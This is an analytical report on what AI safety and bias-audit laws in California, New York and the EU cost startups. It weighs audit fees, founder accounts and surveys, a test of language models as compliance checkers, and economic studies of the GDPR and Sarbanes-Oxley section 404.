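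The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so employers may soon spend more. DLA Piper, which sells legal advice of this kind, advises them to list their hiring tools with a lawyer's help and to consider having outside counsel review their existing audits. At the illustrative rate of $750 an hour, three hours of this advice would cost $2,250, more than the cheapest audit.

New York's experience suggests that an audit law can cost companies very little if they decide for themselves whether it applies and nobody checks. A low total therefore isn't good evidence that full compliance would be cheap. Without checks, a startup that follows the law carefully may also pay for an audit while its competitors don't.

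### The audit clauses that California and New York dropped

SB 53 at first took a slower approach to audits than SB 1047. In July 2025, Wiener agreed to add a yearly audit requirement to the bill, starting in 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The committee wanted to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. It argued that creating a market for auditors was a proper job for government because companies wouldn't create one themselves.

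The auditor would have had to determine whether the developer had substantially followed its own safety protocol, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to judge. SB 1047's auditors would have had the harder task of judging whether a company took reasonable care. Auditing companies against their own protocols also gives them a reason to promise little, since a modest protocol is easier to follow.

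The clause also required each audit to involve at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and at least one with technical expertise in the safety of large models. If two such people each worked for four weeks at The Future Society's assumed rate of $3,000 a day, the audit would cost $120,000. The draft applied only to developers with more than $100 million in yearly revenue, so the fee would have been less than 0.12% of their revenue. An auditor who broke the rules could have been fined up to $10,000, one-twelfth of that fee.

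The delay might have lowered prices by giving auditors four years to train, but audit firms would have hired early only if they trusted the legislature to keep the requirement. The legislature removed it within about two months, before Newsom signed the bill.

Accounts of New York's RAISE Act conflict because the law changed after Hochul first signed it. The December 2025 text required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *From Transparency to Oversight*, an analysis by the law firm Kilpatrick, called this a major difference from California's law but warned that amendments might remove it. The final version, signed in March 2026, "dropped this audit requirement entirely", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A startup that relies on an article about the December text could budget for an audit it doesn't need.

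MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* predicts that safety advocates will push for outside audits again.

### Six large companies must find auditors by 31 December

The largest American developers are about to hire auditors anyway. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a safety accord with President Trump in September 2026. On 3 December, they and the administration's AI task force set a 31 December deadline for hiring external safety auditors. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, reports that the accord is nonbinding. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that each company must also form an internal team to monitor its models' safety, and that there is no penalty for missing the deadline.

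The companies will hire auditors before they have settled the standards for the audits. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the standards for internal controls are due in January. Early contracts may therefore be vague, or the auditors may charge for work they have to redo.

Experts in model safety will probably be harder to hire in the short run, because six rich companies want them in the same month. A smaller frontier developer that needs an evaluation may have to wait or pay more. Over several years the effect could reverse, because the first audits will train people and produce checklists, and some of those people will start firms that need smaller clients. There are no prices yet to show which effect is larger.

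A startup with a hiring tool should notice little change, since a bias audit takes different skills. If investors and large customers come to see an outside audit as normal for any AI company, the startup could still face some pressure to get one.

### Software that checks compliance

If software could do some of this work, thousands of startups could share the software's cost. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* also argues that people can't keep up by hand, because AI systems change so often that a careful assessment may be out of date by the time it is finished. The paper proposes one program to find violations and another to fix them.

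The calculations in a bias audit are easy to automate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a tool that their audit company, Eticas, built for Local Law 144. They still had trouble with the reliability of the data and with how well it represented different groups, and faster calculations don't solve those problems.

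Marino and colleagues tested language models on a harder task, judging whether a system complies with the EU AI Act. They had a language model write 120 extracts from the technical documents of invented products, such as hiring and credit-scoring systems, and build violations into many of them. Each extract dealt with one article of the Act. Three legal experts and ten language models rated each extract from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely), and the researchers compared the models' scores with the experts' median.

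The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median rating on 113 of the 120 extracts. It scored 0.863 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The weakest, o3 mini, scored 0.624 and was much too lenient, rating 54% of the extracts higher than the experts did and only 2% lower. Leniency is more dangerous than harshness because a company that wrongly believes it complies won't fix the problem. Telling another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh made it less lenient but also less accurate overall.

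All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. But a better model can't remove the uncertainty in the law, which led the legal experts to disagree with each other. The three experts rated one credit-scoring extract 1, 5 and 5, so a model that answered 5 matched the median even though one expert thought the system very unlikely to comply.

The test was also easier than real work in that the models had to judge only what was on the page, while a real document may be incomplete, outdated or wrong. *Computational Compliance* therefore calls for information that is complete, current and verifiable. Collecting it would take engineers' time, which startups are already short of.

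Even a perfect checker would save only a small part of the bill. In the EU's 2021 estimates, an outside review of the product documents made up roughly 2% of the one-off cost for a 100-person company without a quality management system. Software that drafted the documents and ran the quality management system would save much more, but Marino and colleagues didn't test that.

A startup would still want a lawyer for decisions that could end up in court. Software can calculate an impact ratio of 0.74, for example, but publishing that number may invite a lawsuit and withholding it may break the law. DLA Piper recommends that a lawyer conduct a "privileged" review of existing audits, which means the company can usually keep the lawyer's advice confidential if somebody sues. A startup that runs the same check with ordinary software may have to hand over the results.

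## What companies themselves report

Few companies publish what they spend on compliance. Accounting rules let them leave the figure out of their financial reports if it is too small to matter to readers. When an engineer spends a month answering a regulator's questions, the company usually records the salary under research and development. The best evidence from companies is therefore a few accounts by founders and a larger number of surveys, mostly from organisations that want lighter or clearer rules.

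### PerceptIn's permits

Wu and Liu, PerceptIn's chief operating officer and chief executive, give the fullest account. Their simulation showed how a fixed cost can eliminate a small company's profit. PerceptIn, which started in 2016 and operates small self-driving vehicles, had budgeted only for ordinary compliance items, such as a safety driver's wages and a waterproof surveillance camera.

China had no rules for PerceptIn's kind of service when the company launched there. PerceptIn wrote its own testing plan and then had to persuade officials that its vehicles were safe. It spent $25,000 a month simulating real traffic situations at a test site, partly to collect results and partly to put on demonstrations for the regulator. None of this $300,000 a year was in the original budget.

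A European city then invited PerceptIn to run a pilot and asked how it would handle the risks in 40 scenarios. The company had set aside 20 person-days and $10,000 for this. It needed 400 person-days and $200,000, because every answer from its engineers led to another round of questions. PerceptIn had estimated the daily cost correctly, at $500, but the work took 20 times as many days as it had planned.

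In Japan, the company spent $500,000 over more than two years on promotion, marketing and preparing materials. It wanted to show the transport ministry a successful local project before discussing operating permits.

Wu and Liu put the average compliance cost of a deployment at $344,000, or 2.3 times the roughly $150,000 spent on research and development. The three episodes average $333,000, and the paper has no breakdown that would explain the difference. The European pilot cost 20 times its $10,000 compliance budget. The popular version of the story, in which a startup budgeted $10,000 and spent $344,000, implies 34 times because it compares the pilot's budget with the average cost of all deployments.

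The ratio of 2.3 also depends on what counts as compliance. A careful company would test a driverless vehicle before letting passengers in even if no law required it, and the marketing in Japan presumably attracted some customers as well as reassuring officials. If PerceptIn would have done half of the Chinese and Japanese work anyway, the average compliance cost across the three episodes would be $200,000, or 1.3 times the cost of research and development, which is still a heavy burden for a startup.

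These were permits to run vehicles in public places, which have little in common with a safety framework for a language model or a notice to job applicants. Wu and Liu had an interest in the outcome, and they chose the episodes to illustrate three problems with budgeting. They don't describe any American projects, although the company also had customers in the United States. Their figures only weakly support their claim that the EU's 17% estimate was too low, because that estimate was for documenting and checking software.

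Wu and Liu blamed the expense on missing standards and didn't ask for less regulation. They wanted a common regulator, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, that could judge AI products and advise governments around the world. PerceptIn's experience in China supports their point about standards, because the company had to invent a test when none existed.

### Three surveys of small technology firms

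Surveys cover many more companies than PerceptIn, but in much less detail. Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) dates from when the EU AI Act was still a draft. The App Association, a trade group for small technology firms, commissioned polls in Europe and the United States in 2025. *79% of Tech Founders Hit by Regulatory Friction* (2026), the most recent, covers a survey of European founders published with CCIA, a technology trade association.

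| Survey | Who was behind it | Who answered | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub France IA, 2022 | appliedAI, a Munich organisation that promotes the use of AI, with startup centres and national AI associations | 113 startups in six EU countries and 15 venture capital firms | Expected costs and effects |
| The App Association, 2025 | The association paid; the polling firm TechnoMetrica did the work | More than 1,000 small technology firms in the EU, UK and US | Delays that firms reported, and losses calculated from them |
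| CCIA, 2026 | DutchBasecamp ran the survey and launched it with CCIA | 155 founders and senior staff, found through networks and open participation | Reported spending, as a share of budget, and lost business under all digital rules |

In the 2022 survey, 63 startups answered the question about cost. About half expected to pay between €160,000 and €330,000, which is close to the EU's official estimates for a small firm without a quality management system. Nearly a fifth expected to pay more. These forecasts only weakly support the official figures, because the law was unfinished and about a third of the startups hadn't looked into it before the survey. One French founder wrote: "Not estimable. We are 4 and do not have a quality referent." A German company that builds AI systems to order feared for its survival because it might need a separate assessment for every client's project.

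The startups expected data governance and risk management to be the hardest requirements, and documentation, record-keeping and human oversight to be more manageable. If they were right, much of the cost would be engineers' time.

According to the survey's summary, 16% of startups were considering giving up AI or leaving the EU. In the main text, that share is about 12%, and 16% is the share that expected the Act to help their business, so the two figures may have been mixed up in the summary. Startups could choose more than one answer, and 113 companies gave 142 answers, so the percentages may not be shares of companies.

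The App Association's polls are more useful because they include a comparison with the United States. Among European developers, 58% said regulation had delayed a launch, and more than a third had removed or downgraded a feature to comply. In the United States, 44% reported delays, although the country has no federal AI law as broad as the EU's, according to Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*. The 14-percentage-point gap is therefore a better guide than the 58% to what European rules add. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the AI Act, because the association was also complaining about privacy and competition law.

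The association estimated that delays cost the average European firm $109,000 to $375,000 a year. No firm reported spending this money. Most of it is savings that firms supposedly missed because new AI models reached them late. For a delay of 12 months, the calculation is:

$1.75 million × 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 = about $312,000

The $1.75 million is a typical firm's yearly operating cost. The other numbers are the share of firms that save money with AI, the share that face delays, the share of savings that depends on the delayed models, and the share that firms can't recover by other means. The formula leaves out how much AI saves. European firms that saved money cut their costs by a median of 8.9%, so the answer should be about $28,000 instead of $312,000, or $7,000 instead of $78,000 for a three-month delay. With this correction, the total loss falls to between $38,000 and $90,000 a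 year.

The remaining $31,000 to $62,000 is lost revenue, and this estimate may also be too high. The association assumed that 29% of all firms had lost clients and that each of those firms had lost 5% to 10% of its revenue. But the 29% appears to be a share of only the firms with delays.

Six in ten European firms in the polls reported getting frontier models late, but access seems to have improved since then. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research institute GovAI, found that no publicly released model was late or missing in either place in the first five months of 2026. However, developers restricted several models to selected organisations.

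The 2026 survey comes closest to measuring spending. Nearly a quarter of the founders said they had spent more than 30% of their budgets on compliance. For a ten-person startup that spends most of its money on salaries, that is roughly three people working full-time on compliance. That share may be realistic for startups in finance or digital health, which DutchBasecamp's interviews covered, because licences and medical approvals are expensive. But the founders were reporting on all EU and national digital rules together. Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties hadn't taken effect, so the 30% can't be the cost of complying with them.

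In the same survey, 45% of founders had paused or cancelled a feature in the past year, 44% had lost a deal or had one delayed, and 21% reported no material effect from regulation. More than half had avoided at least one EU country because of its rules. Electron Libre's *For tech startups, the European Single Market remains largely a fiction* concluded that differences between countries' rules caused more trouble than the strictness of the rules, which resembles PerceptIn's complaint.

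The headline results of these surveys don't include the hours startups spent on compliance or the fees they paid to outside lawyers, the two figures a founder would need most for a budget.

### Startups that can't tell whether they are high-risk

According to the EU's 2021 estimates, a high-risk product would cost a 50-person firm without a quality system more than €200,000 in the first year, while a low-risk one would cost almost nothing. In the 2022 survey, between a third and half of the startups thought their main product would be high-risk. The European Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to fall into that category.

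appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) tried to settle the question by classifying 106 AI systems. It took them from a public library of examples for ten company departments, such as marketing and purchasing. For each system, appliedAI worked out whether it counted as AI, whether the Act applied, whether the Act banned it and whether it was high-risk.

| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
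| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |

The high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on how the unclear cases are classified. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were high-risk and 13 of the 14 for marketing and sales were low-risk, but seven of the ten for accounting and finance were unclear. Most of the unclear classifications came from a few phrases in the drafts. For example, it wasn't clear whether software that predicts when a machine will break is a "safety component" if it isn't part of the machine. It was also unclear whether a company that looks for money laundering because the law requires it is acting on behalf of the police.

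The 40% figure is probably too high for the law as passed. After talking to European institutions, appliedAI noted that most of the unclear systems could turn out to be low-risk. The 2023 study also couldn't take into account the final Act's exemption for some systems in sensitive areas. According to appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, some cases were unclear only because the descriptions lacked detail. A company classifying its own product would know more about it.

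A much larger study, appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, followed in 2026 with funding from Bavaria's digital ministry. A language model sorted 628 German AI startups using the descriptions on their websites, and legal experts reviewed the results. The experts couldn't classify 69 of the startups. Of the other 559, 142 (25%) had at least one high-risk use, 147 (26%) had only duties such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and 270 (48%) were low-risk.

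The institute concluded that the high-risk share was well above the Commission's 5% to 15%, but the Commission's figure was a share of applications, while the study classified each startup by its riskiest use. The startups had about four uses each. If each use had a 7% chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, about a quarter of the startups would have at least one. A startup's products tend to resemble each other, so the true share of high-risk uses is probably above 7%, but it could still be within the Commission's range. The share of startups is more relevant to a founder, because one high-risk product is enough to require a quality system.

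Some of the 69 unclassified startups will stay hard to classify even with better guidance, because their risk level depends on how customers use the product. In the study's example, software for planning shifts might be low-risk if it uses only forecasts of customer numbers, but could easily become high-risk if it uses employees' personal characteristics. A startup in this position may have to ask a lawyer again whenever it adds a feature.

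The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems, with examples, in May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026). The German study was done too early to take these guidelines into account.

The German study also found that high-risk startups had raised €7.2 million on average and low-risk ones €5.7 million, so investors had apparently not avoided the high-risk ones. But the funding data is from July 2024, the month before the Act became law, so it can't show how investors have reacted since.

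### The first year of SB 53

Much of what lawyers have written about SB 53 is advice or prediction, which doesn't show how much legal work companies bought. The law firm ZwillGen expected that developers might have to overhaul their existing safety policies. The JD Supra guide *California SB 53* recommended setting up a working group of lawyers, researchers and security staff, then comparing current practice with the statute line by line. DLA Piper (2025) noted that the law doesn't define which changes to a framework are "material", so a cautious company may ask a lawyer about every edit.

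Reports of what companies found difficult are rarer. In November 2025, before California's law took effect, Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) reported that companies were trying to work out how to publish their safety policies without revealing trade secrets. In the same article, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the companies covered were "basically already doing these things". If so, most of their compliance cost is money they already spend, and the law adds the legal work of deciding what to redact.

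At least one startup had published a safety framework before California's SB 53 required any. The reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a February 2025 framework from Cohere, a Canadian startup that trains language models, and a 2024 framework from NAVER Cloud, which belongs to a large South Korean internet company. SB 53 can't have caused the cost of writing either framework, though both companies could now reuse the documents.

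SB 53 requires only a transparency report from smaller developers, and few startups have to produce even that. Reflection's first open model, for example, appears to fall far below the law's computing threshold.

The best-documented dispute of the first year concerns OpenAI. In September 2026, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking a commitment to publish risk assessments. The group said OpenAI had not published them for its latest models, although the commitment included assessing the danger of losing control of a model. The allegation is not a ruling, but it shows how a promise to assess every new model creates work with every release.

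California may still change how much work the law involves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment in November, treats several basic choices as ones the state has yet to make, including which companies such rules should cover and how detailed the frameworks should be.

### Questions from customers and investors

Startups not covered by these laws may still have to do some of the work if their customers or investors demand it. For SB 53, the evidence is mostly advice. Mondaq's *California enacts SB 53 setting new standards for frontier AI safety disclosures* suggests that businesses using frontier models could require developers by contract to hand over their frameworks and transparency reports. Such terms would mainly affect those developers, and the article doesn't report any business that has used them.

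The 2022 survey, done before the EU's AI Act became law, includes an interview with the founder of a two-year-old European startup that was developing software to warn intensive-care staff of dangerous pressure in a patient's brain. Hospitals were already asking how its AI worked and how it ensured compliance, and the founder said their legal departments would rather do nothing than make a mistake. The founder expected the Act to bring more such questions and worried that explaining the rules to hospitals would leave too little time for the product.

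The same startup faced costs of €300,000 to €400,000 and a wait of about 12 months to have the software certified as a medical device, under rules separate from the AI Act. It couldn't estimate what the Act would add. If a survey had asked this founder about "compliance costs" in general, the answer would mostly have reflected the cost of complying with medical-device law.

Software vendors told appliedAI in 2023 that companies were very reluctant to use an AI product that might be high-risk. A startup can therefore lose sales even if its product turns out to be low-risk. This may have happened to some of the 44% of founders who reported lost or delayed deals in the 2026 survey, though that survey covered all digital rules.

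Some investors expected to check startups too. One venture capital firm told founders in 2022 to "be prepared for an AI Act audit of a VC", and another recommended writing answers to likely questions about the Act before raising money. These were also predictions, but a third firm said it had already decided to move its first major high-risk European investment to the United States because of the possible regulation. Moving a company's legal home also requires lawyers, and an estimate of the cost of complying with the Act would leave out their fees.

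### The companies that don't answer

A founder who has spent months on compliance has more reason to answer a survey about it than one who has barely noticed the law. DutchBasecamp recruited founders for its survey partly through its own network and partly by letting anyone take part, and it warned that the results weren't an estimate for all European startups.

Many small firms probably spend nothing on compliance. *SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act*, based on a June 2025 survey by the Dutch Chamber of Commerce (KVK), found that business owners were still largely unfamiliar with the AI Act. Most of these owners use AI tools rather than build them, so they have fewer duties under the Act, but some AI startups have presumably ignored it as well.

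A survey will overstate the average cost of compliance if startups that spend money on it are more likely to reply. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 startups each spend €100,000 and the other 900 spend nothing. If half of the startups that spend money reply, but only one in twenty of the others do, the survey will get 95 replies with an average of about €53,000, when the true average is €10,000. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same error.

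Figures on relocation may have a similar problem. In the 2026 survey, 24% of founders had moved their headquarters or were considering it, mainly because of regulation. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* compared this with official research showing that roughly one in ten fast-growing EU companies had moved abroad. For startups with venture capital, the Commission's researchers put the share at 3.3% to 4.3%. The survey figure includes founders who were only considering a move, so the figures don't necessarily conflict, but the official ones are a better guide to how many companies leave.

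Surveys can also understate the cost. A startup that closed because it couldn't afford to comply doesn't answer them, and neither does a founder who read the draft law and decided not to start. Companies that change their plans are even harder to spot. The startup working on brain pressure also made AI for music, and in 2022 it was seriously considering giving up its high-risk medical work to concentrate on music. If it did, it would now report no high-risk products and hardly any compliance costs.

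## What happened to small firms under earlier compliance laws

Surveys miss startups that closed or never opened because of a law, but economists can estimate how many there were by comparing companies that the law covered with similar ones that it didn't. It is too early to do much of this for AI safety laws, but older laws required similar paperwork and audits. Researchers have closely studied two of them, the EU's data protection law and an American law that made listed companies pay for an audit of their internal controls.

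### Fewer venture deals after Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) became EU law in April 2016 and took effect on 25 May 2018. Companies that handle the personal data of people in the EU must answer requests to see, correct or erase it, appoint a data protection officer and check their own data handling. They also need people's consent for many uses of the data. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of yearly revenue, whichever is higher.

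Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* that the monthly number of venture deals with EU startups fell by 26.1% relative to the United States after the regulation took effect. They used Crunchbase and VentureXpert data on deals from January 2014 to April 2019, with the United States as the main comparison. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the American change from the European one, so a worldwide boom or slump in venture funding shouldn't affect the result.

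Investment fell more for some startups than for others. The first four figures below come from INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher. The rest come from Jia, Jin and Wagman's *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (2021).

| EU deals | Fall after the GDPR took effect |
|---|---|
| All | 26.1% |
| Startups that rely more on data | About 31% |
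| Startups up to three years old | 30.3% |
| Early-stage deals | 34% |
| A startup's first funding round | 17.8% |
| First round, selling to consumers | 22.7% |
| First round, selling to businesses | 12.4% |

The 34% and 17.8% figures don't measure quite the same thing, because a startup can raise several early-stage rounds. Still, the gap between them is a reason to treat all of these numbers as approximate.

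The main doubt is whether the comparison overstates Europe's loss, since investors may have moved deals from Europe to America. Suppose each has 1,000 deals and the GDPR leads investors to move 100 of Europe's to America. Europe then has 900 and America 1,100, which puts Europe 18% below America although it lost only 10% of its deals. Jia and colleagues found similar effects when they compared the EU with the rest of the world, so an American boom is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But investors could have moved their money to those countries too.

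The data also end within a year of the law's start. The effect was strongest in the first six months and only partly lasted into 2019, so some investors may have been waiting to see how the law worked. An earlier version, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), had only about four months of data from after the law took effect and put the fall in weekly deals at 17.6%. It also gave a range too wide to be of much use for the jobs young startups might lose, between 3,604 and 29,819.

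In a follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (2025), Jia, Jin and colleagues estimated that American investors led 20.6% fewer EU deals after the GDPR. EU investors completed 13% fewer, but that figure could be due to chance. The probability of a deal that included both EU and American investors rose by about 37%. Americans may have relied on European partners because they found it hard to judge from a distance whether a startup complied. If so, a startup could lose an investor even when its legal bill was small.

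A later version, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), has a stronger design. It compares Europe with the United States and also compares industries that depend heavily on data with those that don't. If deals fell by 30% relative to America in the data-heavy industries and by 10% in the others, only the extra 20 percentage points would count as an effect of the GDPR, because a weak European economy, for example, should have hurt both. With this design, funding rounds that had American investors but no EU ones fell by 19.2% in the data-heavy European industries. The design has a drawback for estimating the effects of AI safety laws, though, because it also leaves out any paperwork that cost every European startup the same amount.

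China's Cybersecurity Law, enforced from 2017, had a similar effect. *The Short-Run Effects of the Cybersecurity Law on Venture Capital Investment* (Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou, 2024) also used difference-in-differences and found a sizeable fall in venture investment. The pattern is therefore not unique to Europe, but this law was also about data.

### A third of the apps disappeared

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

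Losing an existing app may not matter much, because its developer knows how many people use it and will probably withdraw it only if it earns too little to justify the cost of compliance. Nobody knows in advance whether a new app will succeed, so a law that discourages new apps will also prevent some good ones. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary by NBER, the research organisation that circulated the paper, puts the fall in successful new apps at more than 40%. The same reasoning applies to startups, because investors can't reliably predict which ones will succeed.

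This study has no proper comparison group. The GDPR covers any developer with users in the EU, wherever the developer is based, so Janßen and colleagues had trouble finding unaffected apps and mostly compared the periods before and after the law took effect. As a check, they looked at Apple's App Store, where the number of new apps also fell by half, from roughly 200,000 a quarter. That makes it unlikely that a clean-up by Google caused the decline, but it doesn't exclude other causes that affected both stores, such as developers running out of easy ideas. The number of new apps had also started to fall before May 2018. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the decline may have had little to do with it at first.

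App exits also don't measure how many companies closed. A developer who withdraws three neglected apps and keeps a profitable one adds three to the count, though the business has hardly suffered.

### Profits fell while sales held up

Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, examined accounts from 2011 to 2020 for 276,638 companies with patents in 31 countries outside the EU. For each industry in each country, they calculated the share of consumer sales that went to people in the EU. If the GDPR was expensive, profits should have fallen most after 2018 in the industries with the largest share.

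Profits at the more exposed technology companies fell by 2.1%, while sales didn't change. Their wage bills and one-off expenses also rose. The effect on profits faded about a year after enforcement began, which is consistent with costs that companies mostly pay once, such as building a system to handle user requests. An established company can absorb a bad year, but a startup with eighteen months of funding may not last long enough to benefit from lower costs later.

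Frey and Presidente conclude that smaller companies bore most of the burden, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the reported estimates vary widely. An earlier version, also called *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), estimated that profits fell by 8% across all industries and by almost twice as much at small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. The trade publication Tech Monitor reported falls of 4.6% at large IT companies and about 12% at small ones.

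The study has other limitations. Its database overrepresents large, old and productive companies, and the sample excludes startups without a patent. The researchers also measured exposure by industry, so two software companies in the same country get the same score even if only one has European customers. They write that they don't necessarily regard the link between the GDPR and profits as causal. A percentage fall in profits also means little for startups that have never made a profit.

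### Paperwork or lost data

Economic research on the GDPR has mostly, though not always, found harm to companies, according to a review by Johnson (2024). But the GDPR required paperwork, legal advice and new procedures, and also restricted how companies could use personal data. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, for example, treats data as an input to production, much like labour or machinery. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't restrict the use of data in this way. Colorado's law deals with personal data, but mostly by requiring notices, corrections and explanations. So only the effect of the GDPR's paperwork and procedures is a fair guide to what these laws might do.

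For apps, the restriction on data was probably a serious blow, because just over two thirds of all app revenue in those years came from advertising. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019, and the answers show both effects:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Complying meant administrative burdens | 85% |
| Complying meant additional costs | 48% |
| Didn't know enough about the rules' details | 36% |
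| Removed an app because of the requirements and costs | One in seven |
| Decided not to launch an app they had developed | One in eleven |
| Lost revenue, among developers who relied on advertising | 38% |

Almost all the developers who sold data to other companies also reported lower revenue. The survey reached only developers still in business, so it probably understates the damage.

The GDPR's compliance work and its limits on advertising can together stop an app that neither would stop alone. Suppose a developer expects to earn €10,000 from an app that costs €8,000 to make. Compliance work costs €1,500, and the advertising limits reduce income by another €1,500. With either one alone, the developer would still make €500 and launch the app. With both, the developer would lose €1,000 and wouldn't launch it. The app would appear in the data as one lost to the GDPR, though a law that required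 only the compliance work wouldn't have stopped it.

First funding rounds for business-facing startups fell by 12.4%, about half as much as those for consumer-facing startups. That figure is better read as a rough upper limit on the effect of paperwork for business-facing startups. Many of them use less personal data, so paperwork and uncertainty may explain most of the drop, but the data restrictions probably contributed too, because plenty of business software handles personal data.

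The study of profits comes closest to measuring the cost of paperwork, because profits fell but sales did not. The 2.1% fall in profits was much smaller than the fall in new apps, which halved. Perhaps most of the harm to apps came from the limits on advertising, or perhaps the paperwork hurt tiny developers far more than established companies with patents. These studies don't show which explanation is right.

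AI laws share the GDPR's uncertainty. Startups that depended on large platforms such as Google and Facebook often had to wait for the platforms to announce how they would comply with the GDPR, and many platforms did so only around the day it took effect. A startup that turns a big lab's model into a hiring tool could face the same problem in Colorado, where it needs facts about the model from the lab to complete its own documents.

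### The audit of internal controls

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, is the closest parallel to the yearly audit in SB 1047. It requires managers of a listed company to assess the company's internal controls, the procedures that keep its financial reports accurate, such as a rule that two people approve every large payment. Under section 404(b), outside auditors must test these controls and report on whether they work, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Costs of Complying with SOX’s Internal-Controls Audit Requirement*. An AI safety auditor would also spend much of the time examining procedures.

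Companies had to comply first if their public float, the market value of the shares that insiders don't own, was $75 million or more. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, repeatedly postponed the duty for companies with smaller floats.

The $75 million cut-off gave researchers a much better comparison than the GDPR did, because a company with a float of $76 million is very like one with $74 million, but only the larger one had to comply. Iliev (2010) used this cut-off in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, along with a second one that let foreign companies below $700 million delay the auditor's report. He found that section 404 made companies report their earnings more conservatively, as Congress had intended. He also found that it imposed costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies.

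Market value is a useful measure because it reflects all the costs and benefits shareholders expect from the law, including fees, staff time and more reliable accounts. Suppose section 404 costs a company $500,000 a year, and shareholders value a permanent saving of $1 a year at $10. The company's value would fall by $5 million, which is 6.7% of a $75 million float but 0.5% of a $1 billion one. If better accounts were worth $2 million to shareholders, the net loss would be $3 million.

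A fall in market value would be weaker evidence against an AI safety law than against section 404. Section 404 mainly protects shareholders, so both its costs and its benefits should show up in the share price. An audit that prevents a cyberattack mostly benefits people who own no shares in the developer, so an AI safety law could lower the value of every company it covered and still do more good than harm.

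The result applies only to companies near the cut-off in the law's first years, when auditors were still learning the work and companies were writing down their procedures for the first time. Later audits may have been cheaper. But financial auditors were already licensed and had long experience of checking company records. The first auditors under SB 1047, like those who did New York City's bias audits, would have had no licences or settled methods, so a startup's first safety audit could have gone less smoothly.

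### Staying below $75 million

Iliev's comparison is less reliable if companies could choose which side of the threshold they fell on, and some apparently could. *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* found that companies near the threshold temporarily lowered their market value in the quarters that determined whether they had to comply, while the value of comparable companies rose. One method was to report lower earnings to reduce investors' expectations. Companies with powerful chief executives were more likely to lower their value. The study also found some evidence of insider trading.

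If companies that dislike audits cluster just below the size threshold, they are no longer similar to the companies just above it. Researchers can reduce this problem by grouping companies by the size they were before anyone knew about the rule.

The cut-off may also have affected how companies raised money. Selling new shares increases the public float, but borrowing doesn't. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) argues that this made selling shares a more expensive way for small companies to raise money and borrowing a cheaper one. Borrowing is risky for a young company without a steady income to repay the loan. There is also evidence that some companies stayed small by investing less and paying more cash to shareholders, which would do more lasting harm than a few months of pessimistic earnings reports.

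How a company avoids a threshold depends on what the threshold measures. SB 53 uses revenue over a whole calendar year, so a company could not stay under the threshold by talking down its share price in one quarter. But a developer just short of $500 million could postpone its heavier duties by a year by delaying a large sale from December to January.

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act permanently exempted the smallest listed companies, those below $75 million, from the outside audit, which they had not yet been required to buy. The JOBS Act of 2012 excused most newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC also exempted many companies with less than $100 million in revenue.

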